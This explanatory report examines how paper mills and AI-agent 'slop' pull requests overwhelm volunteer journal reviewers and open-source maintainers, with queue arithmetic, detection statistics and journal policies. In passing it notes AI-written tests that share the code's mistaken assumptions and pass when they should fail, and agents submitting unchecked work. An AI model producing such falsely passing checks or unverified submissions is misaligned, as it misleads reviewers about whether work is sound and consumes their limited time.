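# Protecting Volunteer Reviewers from Floods of Machine-Generated Submissions

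## Why cheap submissions overwhelm volunteer reviewers

Many institutions depend on work that strangers send them, and on a much smaller group of people who decide what to keep. A scientific journal publishes research by authors its editors have mostly never met. An open-source software project, whose code anyone may read, use and change, takes in fixes and new features from programmers all over the world. Each is a gatekeeper, a person or body that decides whether to accept outside submissions. Each has a limited review capacity, which is the number of submissions its reviewers, mostly volunteers, can properly judge in a given time. From about 2020 journals faced a flood of fabricated papers, and since 2025 software projects have faced a flood of AI-written code and bug reports.

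### How journals and software projects judge a submission

After an author submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor reads it and either rejects it immediately (desk rejection) or asks specialists in the subject to review it. These peer reviewers write reports, and the editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, often sending the revised version out for another round of review. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, counted 13,068 submissions to four ecology journals over eight years, with an average of 2.1 reviews each.

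Journals have traditionally not paid reviewers. Petchey and colleagues suggest that reviewers act from professional duty, or to see unpublished work early, or to learn from the comments of editors and other reviewers. Early access matters less now that many authors post drafts online before submitting them. Reciprocity still gives reviewers some reason to volunteer, since they are also authors who need reviews of their own papers. Among 4,055 ecologists who both submitted papers and received invitations to review, 44% supplied more than twice as many reviews as their own papers required and 20% supplied less than half, if co-authors share responsibility for reviewing in return equally. If the submitting author is solely responsible, the figures become 12% and 52%. Publishers have salaried staff and an income. In many cases authors pay a fee once a journal accepts their paper, and according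 to GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, a rejection can cost a publisher thousands of dollars.

In a software project the submission is usually a pull request, a proposed change that a contributor sends through a hosting site such as GitHub. Automated tests typically run first to check whether the changed software still builds and behaves correctly. Then a maintainer, someone with the authority to accept changes, reads the altered lines, asks about them, and either merges the change into the project's code or closes the request. Besides checking that the code works, maintainers must judge its fit with the project's design, its test coverage and the burden of maintaining it in later years, according to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*.

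Some maintainers are paid by companies that use the software, but many are unpaid. Their work brings them better software and, occasionally, a successor, when a user who started with a small fix moves on to larger ones and eventually joins the core developers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in exchange.

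### Paper mills and AI agents

In *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals and publishers, defines a paper mill as an individual, group or organisation that "aims to manipulate the publication process" to get articles published for financial gain.

Paper mills were working at scale well before generative AI. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who searches published papers for suspect images, described the trade at COPE's forum in September 2020. Typical customers were doctors at Chinese hospitals who needed a published paper to finish medical school or win promotion, but had no time or laboratory for research. Mills sold them manuscripts or places on author lists. To produce manuscripts in bulk, mills probably used templates of premade sentences in which only the technical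 terms changed, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They favoured topics that were easy to fake. *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* points to studies of single human genes, which need only small, easily invented datasets and which a mill can multiply by pairing each gene with different cancers. Some mills allegedly sent one manuscript to several journals at once, and supplied false names and contact details where a journal let authors recommend reviewers. Each paper looked genuine by itself, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared many. The publisher Wiley eventually retracted more than 11,300 articles, mostly from its Hindawi division.

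A mill still needed writers and paying customers, but an AI agent can carry out a task over many steps without either. It can find a bug, write a fix and submit it with little or no human supervision. Maintainers use the word "slop" for low-value AI-generated work that someone submits without checking. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) distinguishes slop from spam because spam serves a commercial or criminal interest, whereas slop can come from a person who sincerely wants to help.

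### What the effort of submitting used to do

Contributing to open source once meant joining a mailing list, learning a project's habits, formatting a patch correctly and explaining why it mattered. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open-source programmes, writes that this effort filtered for engagement, though it did not guarantee quality. It also kept out people with something to offer, so many projects worked to reduce it. Now a pull request takes seconds to generate, but Wolf writes that reviewing one takes as much effort as before.

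Economists and biologists have a theory of why effort filters at all. A signal is informative when sending it pays for those with something good to offer and does not pay for the rest. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, applied the theory to journals. Let B be the value to an author of a paper in a high-ranking journal and b its value in a low-ranking one. The high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability P_h and weak ones with a smaller probability P_l, and submitting there costs the author C. Authors of good papers try the high-ranking journal, and authors of weak ones stay away, only if

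P_h(B − b) > C > P_l(B − b).

Suppose that B − b is 10, P_h is 0.5 and P_l is 0.1. Any cost between 1 and 5 then sorts the papers correctly. At a cost of 0.5, every author gains by submitting every paper to the top venue.

Weak work can also take more effort to submit than good work, because it is harder to make a poor study look compelling. Tiokhin and colleagues show that this difference widens the range of submission costs at which authors sort themselves honestly by the quality of their work. AI reduces the difference by making fluent prose equally easy to produce for both. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* and found that scientists who adopted language models for drafting produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Language-model use also reversed the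 relationship between complex writing and quality, so elaborate prose no longer indicates a strong paper.

An honest author who submits a paper to a journal still waits months for a decision and cannot submit it elsewhere in the meantime. A paper mill can avoid that restriction by submitting to several journals at once. A software contributor with an AI agent can have pull requests open in dozens of projects and lose nothing by waiting.

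Judging a submission may not take as much effort as before, since AI can help reviewers too. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that GitHub's Copilot reviewer eased the load on maintainers. Contributors sent more pull requests in the first few months, after which contributions fell below those of comparable projects without the tool. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion than reviewers of human-written code. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience, offer an explanation. A pull request may have a polished description and passing tests and still leave the reviewer to work out why the change exists, what it might break and who will maintain it. They call this missing groundwork "reviewability debt". The effort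 per submission may therefore rise or fall a little, but as long as a person must approve each one, total review time rises with the number that arrive.

Good submissions can overwhelm reviewers too, because even an accurate report takes time to confirm. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, described "a high volume high quality flood" of mostly AI-assisted security reports in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026).

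Overload can also make itself worse. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a journal whose reviewers judge less accurately as their load grows. Less accurate reviews give weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit them, and the load grows again. In their model the reward for publishing and the cost of submitting matter only through their ratio, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the reward. Journals that rely on unpaid reviewers can't respond to a shortage by raising wages, as an ordinary employer would.

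### Reviewers' time as a commons

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that the flood of machine-generated submissions is a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 imagined herders sharing a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. In software, the shared resource is review capacity. A contributor who submits unchecked code gains a higher contribution count and perhaps a bug bounty, while reviewers have to spot rigged tests and maintainers have to trace faults later.

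The argument explains why appeals to good manners are unlikely to be enough, but the analogy is loose in places. Hardin's herders ruin their own pasture, but a contributor who sends one pull request and never returns loses nothing when the maintainer burns out, so the harm looks more like pollution from outside. The analogy suits journals better, because authors and reviewers are largely the same people and journals draw on one pool of reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross expect each journal to desk-reject too few papers, because it gets the whole benefit of a review while all the journals share the burden of a tired reviewer.

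Reviewer time also differs from a shared pasture in that maintainers can refuse submissions. Stenberg acknowledged this about curl's queue of reports in a passage quoted by Willison (2026): "we certainly could ignore them all if we wanted". The team doesn't ignore them because it feels responsible for the work and takes pride in it. Much of the depletion therefore comes from reviewers' own sense of duty, and a rule that allows them to stop may relieve them even if just as many submissions arrive.

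However, projects that shut out strangers can also reduce their future supply of reviewers because, as Afroz and colleagues warn, they cut off newcomers who would have become maintainers. Review capacity can also shrink in projects that stay open. On a mailing list for open-source mentors that Afroz and colleagues analysed, one participant wrote that reviewing beginners' mistakes used to be enjoyable because the mistakes showed a real effort to learn, but that it now felt like "free work for robots". Baltes and colleagues do not conclude that ruin is inevitable, and they draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules.

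### The arithmetic of a queue

If a gatekeeper has ten reviewers who each give three hours a week, and a full review takes an hour and a half, they can judge 20 submissions a week. While 18 arrive each week, everyone gets an answer. If arrivals rise to 45, the backlog grows by 25 every week. After eight weeks, 200 submissions are waiting, which is ten weeks' work even if nothing more comes in.

A quick first look can reduce the number of full reviews, but it also takes reviewer time. Ten minutes on each of 45 submissions takes 7.5 hours and leaves 22.5, enough for 15 full reviews. Reviewers therefore keep up only if the first look removes the other 30. If it removes 20, the backlog still grows by 10 a week. In general, with H reviewer hours, N arrivals, t hours for a first look and r for a full review, the first look must remove at least N − (H − tN)/r submissions.

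Suppose the original 18 submissions are all worth reading and the 27 new ones are all worthless. Even if the first looks never produce a mistake, they take so much time that reviewers can read only 15 of the 18 good submissions. An automatic check that took no human time and judged just as well would have to remove only 25 submissions to leave time for all 18. At 180 submissions a week, the ten-minute first looks alone would take all 30 hours. If the extra submissions are sound, as many of curl's are, no filter can fairly remove them, so the reviewers must work faster, grow in number or leave good work unread.

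### Where the two settings differ

Journals have had several more years of this than software projects, but four differences affect how far their methods carry over.

A software maintainer can run a proposed fix and see whether the bug disappears, but a journal editor cannot repeat a cell experiment. COPE warns that even the raw data may not help, because genuine and fabricated files are hard to tell apart without help from the author's institution. Software tests have limits too, because AI-generated tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they check and so pass when they should fail, as Baltes and colleagues point out.

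Software projects keep a history of every change, so a maintainer can usually revert a bad one after merging it, although a security flaw may have reached users by then. A journal can only retract a bad paper, which means publicly announcing that readers can no longer rely on it. By that time, other researchers may have spent months trying to build on the paper.

**Unlike paper mills, many agent users do not mean to deceive.** A well-meaning contributor can often give a useful answer when a project asks how they checked a change, whereas a mill will invent one. But maintainers report people padding their CVs with generated contributions, and some worry about attackers building up respectable-looking profiles before slipping in malicious code.

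Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher, has an ethics and integrity team that handled almost 4,000 cases in 2023, half of them involving paper mills. Few software projects could staff a similar team. But publishers that earn a fee on acceptance have a reason to let doubtful papers through, while volunteer maintainers earn nothing by merging bad code.

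## Measuring a flood of submissions

A gatekeeper that suspects a flood needs to measure how fast submissions are arriving and how many of them are bad. Arrivals are easy to count, but judging submissions takes the same reviewer time that the flood is already using up. Most estimates of the bad share therefore rely on a proxy, such as retractions, a detection program's results or labels that maintainers attach. Each proxy misses some bad work and wrongly counts some good work as bad.

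### Sudden growth at a journal

*Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, a Hindawi journal, used to publish about 200 papers a year. In 2022 it had published 2,429 by late October, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022). Most of the increase came through special issues, themed collections that a guest editor usually runs instead of the regular board. A typical special issue held about 200 papers.

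Some growth is normal. Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* reports that researchers worldwide published 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024, up from 3.9 million five years earlier. A journal that grew by about half over those five years only kept pace with worldwide output, whereas the Hindawi journal grew twelvefold in less than a year.

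Nick Wise, the Cambridge researcher who raised the alarm, did not treat the growth as proof of fraud. A journal can expand and still check its papers if it recruits staff and reviewers at the same pace. He examined one special issue, on energy emissions from digital devices, using checks that required no knowledge of wireless networks. He found papers about table tennis and childhood literacy. The issue's 62 papers cited one academic at a Jordanian university 139 times. Only four authors gave email addresses that matched their institutions, while 51 used the same little-known domain.

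Wise had to work from published papers because outsiders rarely see what a journal receives. By the time Wise saw the suspect papers, they had already passed review. The publisher could have noticed the rise in submissions months earlier, but Wise argued that publishers don't see rapid growth as a red flag because growth is their business model.

### Estimating how many papers are fake

In June 2022 COPE and STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, released a study of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers. The suspect share ranged from 2% at some journals to 46% at others, according to GIJN. According to a passage from the study quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills*, most journals see about 2%, but suspect submissions rise sharply once a mill gets papers accepted at a journal. An industry average is little help to an editor, since a journal with 1,000 submissions a year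 might receive 20 suspect papers or 460. The data came from the publishers' own investigations, so journals with known problems may be overrepresented.

Many publishers now estimate the share with software. GIJN reports that Wiley's detection tool flags up to one in seven submissions. The flagged share differs from the fake share, because any such tool misses some fakes and wrongly flags some genuine papers (false positives). Let s be the true share of fakes, d the fraction of fakes that the tool flags and e the fraction of genuine papers that it flags by mistake. The flagged share f is then

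f = ds + e(1 − s), so s = (f − e) / (d − e).

Suppose a tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine papers. If it flags 14% of a journal's submissions, about 10.6% are fake. If only 2% are fake, it flags 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction works only if somebody has measured both rates by checking a sample by hand.

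Outsiders cannot make that correction for a widely quoted estimate by Adam Day, who directs the detection company Clear Skies. Day calculated that paper mills produced as many as 2% of the scientific works published in 2022, and closer to 3% in biology and medicine. He did not publish the analysis or explain how his detection tool works, partly to stop mills from learning to evade it. Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works* reports that critics worried the tool might flag legitimate studies that follow a template similar to the mills'.

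Retractions are firmer evidence, because journals usually investigate before retracting, but they come late. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* identified 1,182 mill papers retracted up to June 2022. The oldest dated from 2004, but no journal retracted a mill paper until 2016. By 2021 mill papers accounted for 772 of 3,544 retractions, or 21.8%.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, tried to measure how many paper-mill articles journals fail to retract. They merged specialists' lists of suspected mill papers, which gave them 32,786 articles. They matched 29,956 of these to an index of the scientific literature, and journals had retracted only 8,589 of the matched articles, or 28.7%. Extrapolating from current trends, they expect journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected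 mill papers. Annual retraction counts are also uneven because publishers announce retractions in bulk. In 2023 most retractions came in batches of more than ten, so a jump in the count may only mean that a publisher has finished an investigation.

They also found that the number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, retracted papers every 3.3 years, and papers with comments on PubPeer, a site where scientists post concerns about published work, every 3.6 years. All scientific publications together doubled every 15 years. Suspected mill papers therefore grew by about 59% a year, compared with about 5% for science as a whole. If both trends continue, the mills' share of the literature will double about every 20 months (1 / (1/1.5 − 1/15) years).

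Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of this growth may come from people searching harder. Part of their list came from the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that filters 130 million old and new papers every week. A search that treats papers from all years alike should be less prone to this error, though it finds only the signs it looks for. The finding that suspected fraud is growing faster than science is therefore more certain than the exact figure of 1.5 years.

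Their comparison of closely related subfields of RNA biology accounts better for uneven scrutiny. Journals issued corrections to between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in every subfield, which suggests that readers checked them all about equally. Retractions ranged from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% for papers linking microRNAs to cancer. Since scrutiny was similar, the gap probably reflects differences in the papers themselves. A software project can similarly compare the acceptance rates of pull requests from outsiders and from its core team over the same weeks. If reviewers have simply become stricter, both rates should fall.

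### Pull requests compared with a forecast

Software leaves a fuller record of submissions than publishing does, because public GitHub projects usually show rejected pull requests as well as accepted ones. From that record, Afroz and colleagues collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. These came from 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. After removing accounts marked as bots, they totalled the activity by week. They fitted a statistical model to the usual level and weekly variation in 2023 and 2024, then projected both through 2025. They estimated the flood's effect as the gap between the projection and the actual activity.

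| Who submitted | Pull requests, against forecast | Share merged, against forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The extra volume came to about 520 pull requests a week, or 27,000 over the year. That averages fewer than two a week per project, but some projects had far more. Kibana, a data-display tool, received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025.

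The percentages in the last column are relative. For one-time contributors, the merged share fell by about nine percentage points, which implies a drop from roughly 50% to 41%. The fall was much smaller for recurring contributors. Afroz and colleagues define a one-time contributor as someone who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue, so recurring contributors include core developers but also anyone whose agent submitted twice. One-time contributors supplied only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and recurring contributors supplied almost all the rest.

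The overall merged share fell by less than the share in either group, which is odd because the mix of contributors barely changed. This is probably because the model forecast each series separately, so the forecasts do not add up exactly. A change of a point or two therefore means little, but this mismatch is much too small to explain the nine-point drop.

To test their method, Afroz and colleagues reran it as though the flood had begun in January 2024, when a sound method should find little. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which supports their 2025 results for pull requests. They did find significant effects on issues, so projects' handling of issues was already changing before 2025. Their results for issues, such as a volume 8.12% below forecast, are therefore weak evidence about AI.

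The pull-request results also lack a comparison group of similar projects unaffected by AI, so the gap includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. The researchers did not identify which pull requests AI had written, and they removed bot accounts, which excluded agents that submit through them. The data end in December 2025.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

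*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted only submissions that somebody had judged to be bad. Maintainers often rename or label pull requests they consider slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for titles and labels with wording such as "slop" or "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches. One researcher checked these and removed 173 false matches, such as pull requests that bots had opened, leaving 1,786 from 76 projects.

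The first labelled request dates from July 2024. The monthly count stayed between zero and five for about a year, reached 50 in October 2025, and then levelled off at 342, 327 and 335 in May, June and July 2026. At least nine in ten of the labelled requests date from 2026, after the end of the data that Afroz and colleagues used, so their 6.8% doesn't reflect this later surge.

Two projects received about 42% of the 1,786 requests: Transformers, an AI library from the company Hugging Face, with 454, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, with 291. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five. The requests were much less concentrated by submitter. They came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which sent only one, though one sent 52. Click's 291 came from 256 accounts, so banning repeat offenders would have stopped few of them.

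Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 submissions and closed 1,748 without merging, and 27 were still open when the researchers collected them. Half of those closures came within about six and a half hours. Most submissions were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files. Two-thirds linked to an existing issue, so most submitters, or their agents, had found something that looked worth fixing. Submitters initially disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

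The count is a lower bound because the search finds only maintainers who use this vocabulary. It misses slop that a project closes without a label or labels "invalid". It also misses deleted requests, and seven of the 1,786 disappeared between collection and analysis. The word "slop" became popular during 2025, so part of the rise may reflect maintainers adopting the term.

The count also depends on the judgement of maintainers, who can miss slop or mislabel honest work. Some gave no reason for flagging a request except that it looked AI-generated, and a human beginner's clumsy first attempt could get the same label. Only 4.1% of submitters protested, but discouraged beginners may leave without protesting. The figure of 1,786 is therefore a minimum for requests that maintainers regarded as slop, and some of those may be honest work.

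A project can estimate its share of bad submissions more fairly by picking 100 recent ones at random, hiding any labels, and asking an experienced reviewer to judge each one. If 10 prove worthless, the true share probably lies between about 5% and 18%. At the hour and a half assumed earlier for a full review, this takes 150 hours, so a small project might sample only 30 and accept a wider range.

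### Agent pull requests across GitHub

These 1,786 requests are very few compared with GitHub's totals. Agents opened 17 million pull requests on the platform in March 2026, according to an interview with its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, on the podcast AI & I. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub for more than 17 million a month in June. By October developers were merging 220 million pull requests a month from all sources, Willison (2026) reported from the company's annual conference, up from 43.2 million a month the year before (GitHub, *Octoverse*, 2025).

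Most of this work is never sent to a stranger for review. Willison, a programmer who runs his own open-source projects, writes that most of his changes now arrive as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex opened for him. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, in which a single developer usually did the reviewing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) notes that many agent pull requests are opened under the account of a frequent contributor to the project. The 17 million figure therefore measures how much people use agents, and a maintainer cannot infer from it how much unwanted work to expect.

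Agents' work is also far from uniformly poor. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people. All were from between December 2024 and July 2025, and most were in projects with more than 100 stars. For merged changes, Kraishan checked whether a developer recorded a reversal within 90 days in the file that the change had altered most.

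| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Reversal within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |

Codex's changes were reversed about half as often as people's, and Devin's were reversed more often. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. Such patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times longer than the others.

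Reversal rates cover only code that had already passed review, so they don't measure how much bad work reviewers rejected. The share of pull requests merged is a closer measure, and it ranges from 43% to 83%. These shares aren't a clean ranking, though, because developers chose which agent to use for which task, and many of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human sample.

Newer figures suggest that acceptance is rising. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents' public activity, reports a merged share of 68.2% for Copilot's agent over eight recent weeks, compared with 43% in Kraishan's sample, though the two cover different sets of projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in a million open-source repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, while the rejected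 share of contributions fell.

This evidence is consistent with a flood of slop if insiders and strangers use agents differently. A developer who knows a project gives an agent a sensible task and checks the result, while a stranger may do neither. Counting every AI-written pull request as part of the flood would therefore be misleading, and a project learns more by recording who submitted each one.

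### Numbers worth tracking

Most journals and software projects already have the records they need to track a few measurements over time. Weekly submission totals for the year before the increase began are the most useful baseline, because without them reviewers and editors can't tell a flood from a busy month.

Arrivals per reviewer is the week's new submissions divided by the number of people who completed at least one review that week. Dividing by everyone with permission to review would understate the load, since many of them may have stopped reviewing. The ten reviewers in the earlier example could each handle two full reviews a week, so 18 submissions (1.8 each) were manageable and 45 (4.5 each) were not. Kibana's growth in 2025 would matter much less if its pool of reviewers had grown at the same rate.

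Backlog is easiest to understand in weeks of work, calculated by dividing the number of submissions awaiting a reviewer by the number that reviewers decide each week. Treude and Baltes note that the main repository of the programming language Rust had 1,281 open pull requests when its maintainers wrote their AI policy. If the team decided 400 a week, that would be about three weeks of work, but at 40 a week it would be about 32. Submissions waiting for their authors to make changes belong in a separate count. So do bulk closures, because a script that closes 500 old requests shrinks the backlog without anyone reviewing them.

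An overall acceptance rate can hide a larger change within one group. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, the overall rate fell about 1% below forecast, while the rate for one-time contributors fell by 18%. A software project can calculate separate rates for core developers, returning outsiders and newcomers, and a journal can separate special issues from regular ones. Recent submissions need time to be reviewed before they are counted, because few will have been accepted yet. A falling rate may mean that submissions are worse or that reviewers are less patient, and a blind sample like the one described above can help to distinguish these causes.

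A project or journal can count first-time submitters on the day they arrive, but it can identify one-time contributors only after they fail to return. Fifty newcomers who send one request each call for a different response than one account that sends fifty. It also helps to record how many newcomers submit again within, say, three months. If that number falls sharply after a project tightens its rules, the rules may be driving away future maintainers along with the slop. A journal can look for clusters among its new authors, such as the 51 who shared an email domain in the special issue that Wise examined.

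Time to first response is the wait between a submission and the first reply from a person. Kraishan measured it this way and found a median of 12.6 hours for Claude Code's long pull requests, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'. A median over answered submissions leaves out those that never got a reply, so a project should also record the share still unanswered after two weeks.

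Waiting times are likely to become harder to measure. Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review changes in a conversation with an agent. This may leave no comment on the pull request, so the change looks unreviewed. Projects that turn off pull requests drop out of samples of new pull requests. If the worst-hit projects do this first, the remaining data will make the flood look milder than it is.

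## Limiting how much outsiders can submit

A gatekeeper that receives more submissions than its reviewers can judge may limit them before anyone reads them. It can pause a whole channel, ban one category of submission, cap what each person sends, or admit only people it already knows. If software enforces the limit, reviewers avoid even the ten-minute first look at each blocked submission. First looks took a quarter of their time in the earlier example of 45 submissions a week. But the gatekeeper also turns people away without seeing their work.

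### Pausing a channel

*The Hospitalist* (2025) reported that *Neurosurgical Review*, a medical journal, temporarily stopped accepting letters and comments after a wave of AI-generated ones. Letters are easy to mass-produce because they are short and need no new data, yet authors can still list them on a CV. Hindawi also temporarily paused its special issues. GitHub has long let software projects set a temporary "interaction limit" that stops some users from taking part while a burst of activity dies down.

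Pausing a channel removes all the work it was creating, and nobody has to decide which submissions are suspect. A pause works best for a channel the gatekeeper can do without, such as letters to a journal, which can still publish research without them. But pausing letters also shuts out readers who want to formally correct a mistake in a published paper. Submitters can wait out the pause or go to another journal. Unless the gatekeeper uses the time to change how it handles the channel, the same submissions are likely to return when it reopens.

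### Banning one category of paper

Publishers turned to a narrower rule, a ban on one category of submission, after a surge of papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The US government runs this survey in two-year cycles, interviewing, examining and testing about 10,000 people in each, and a recent release covered more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software extracts it automatically.

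Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, with a health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The 341 papers in their sample appeared in 147 journals.

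The papers covered 169 factors and 138 conditions, or about 23,000 possible pairings. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, nearly 1,200 of those pairings would look like discoveries even if no factor were linked to any condition. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers on depression that each reported a significant link. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 13 links remained significant. They could count only published tests, so a correction that included failed and unpublished ones would probably leave fewer.

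Journals can't easily remove such papers later, because the data are real. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, made this point about a similar flood of papers that mine FAERS, a US database of 31.8 million voluntary reports of drug side effects and medication errors. "It's useless papers, but they are not fake," he said in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), then added, "Probably." About 100 of these papers appeared in 2021 and 600 in 2024.

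Publishers adopted rules of varying strictness:

- Frontiers, which had published 22% of the NHANES papers in the sample, has required independent validation of all health-dataset studies since May 2025. Authors must therefore confirm a result with evidence from outside the original dataset.
- PLOS introduced common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset, and asks authors of observational studies to submit a reporting checklist.
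- *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, a Taylor & Francis journal, decided in July 2025 to consider FAERS studies of this type only when its editors invite them.

Ide and Nakayama (2026) write in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the first two publishers refuse studies based solely on NHANES without additional research. But PLOS's own wording leaves more to the editor's judgement.

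The rules did reduce how many of these papers some journals published. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 FAERS studies in 2024, but only nine between updating its guidelines in 2025 and mid-September that year. It had rejected 739 since July 2024, about 50 a month, so authors were still sending them. Rejecting a paper before peer review takes much less work than a full review, but a person or program still has to recognise that it belongs to the restricted category.

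Taylor & Francis first added resources for checks before review, but still found the volume hard to manage. The journal was rejecting over 80% of submissions. If that rate applied to FAERS studies, of which it published 174 in 2024, it received at least 870 of them. Under an invitation-only rule, editors don't have to assess each one.

It is harder to tell whether authors stopped writing the papers. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that mention any of nine heavily used health datasets, including NHANES and FAERS. The total rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the earlier trend predicted. Genomics papers, their comparison group, grew 1.4-fold over the same period. But many of the 2025 papers must have been in progress before the rules took effect, and the researchers warn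 that authors may yet change their behaviour.

Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that authors were abandoning one dataset for another. Papers on CDC WONDER, a set of US public health statistics, grew 17-fold between 2022 and 2025, and those on TriNetX, a network of patient records, grew eightfold. Both accelerated most in 2025, when the publishers were tightening their rules, but the authors were largely different people. Growth came mainly from China for NHANES and FAERS papers, from Pakistan for CDC WONDER papers, and from the United States for TriNetX papers. Even so, authors would find it harder to evade Frontiers' rule by switching datasets than a ban on FAERS alone, because the rule covers every health dataset.

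Authors can also take the same paper to another journal. The 341 NHANES papers were spread so widely that no single journal could have stopped many of them. Submissions across publishing have continued to rise. Journals that use ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. These figures come from *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) by Dahl, who manages the platform.

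A publisher could learn more from its own records. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes an unnamed publisher that saw a sudden rise in papers from one type of public dataset and had no policy for them. Its staff wrote guidance on validation and quality, then began rejecting papers that fell short without sending them to peer review. They also decided in advance to monitor whether submission patterns changed, whether quality improved and whether rejection letters made the new requirements clear. The case study gives no results, but the method is a good one for any gatekeeper, who would need a baseline to show that a new rule works.

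Category bans also exclude useful research. A FAERS-style analysis suggested that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might increase the risk of bladder cancer. Later studies supported the finding, and regulators changed the drug's label. Khouri estimated that 60 to 70% of label changes after a drug goes on sale originate in databases like FAERS. Liu Wei of Zhengzhou University, who has published several FAERS studies, argued in a comment on the Retraction Watch article that stricter review would be better than a halt. Another commenter, who reviews such papers, replied that there were far too many for competent referees to filter. Both are partly right, but a journal that can assess only a fraction of these papers will miss some good ones with or without a ban.

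Validation rules are less harsh than an outright ban because an author can satisfy them with more work. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, called the policies reasonable in NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which owns the survey, has kept the data open and published advice for editors instead. NCHS (2026) advises them to check, for example, that authors have weighted the sample to represent the population and allowed for the way the survey recruits people in clusters. Spick and colleagues would go further and limit access to some datasets, or make researchers register their analysis plans in advance. Those measures would apply whichever journal an author chose, but they would also burden every honest user of the data.

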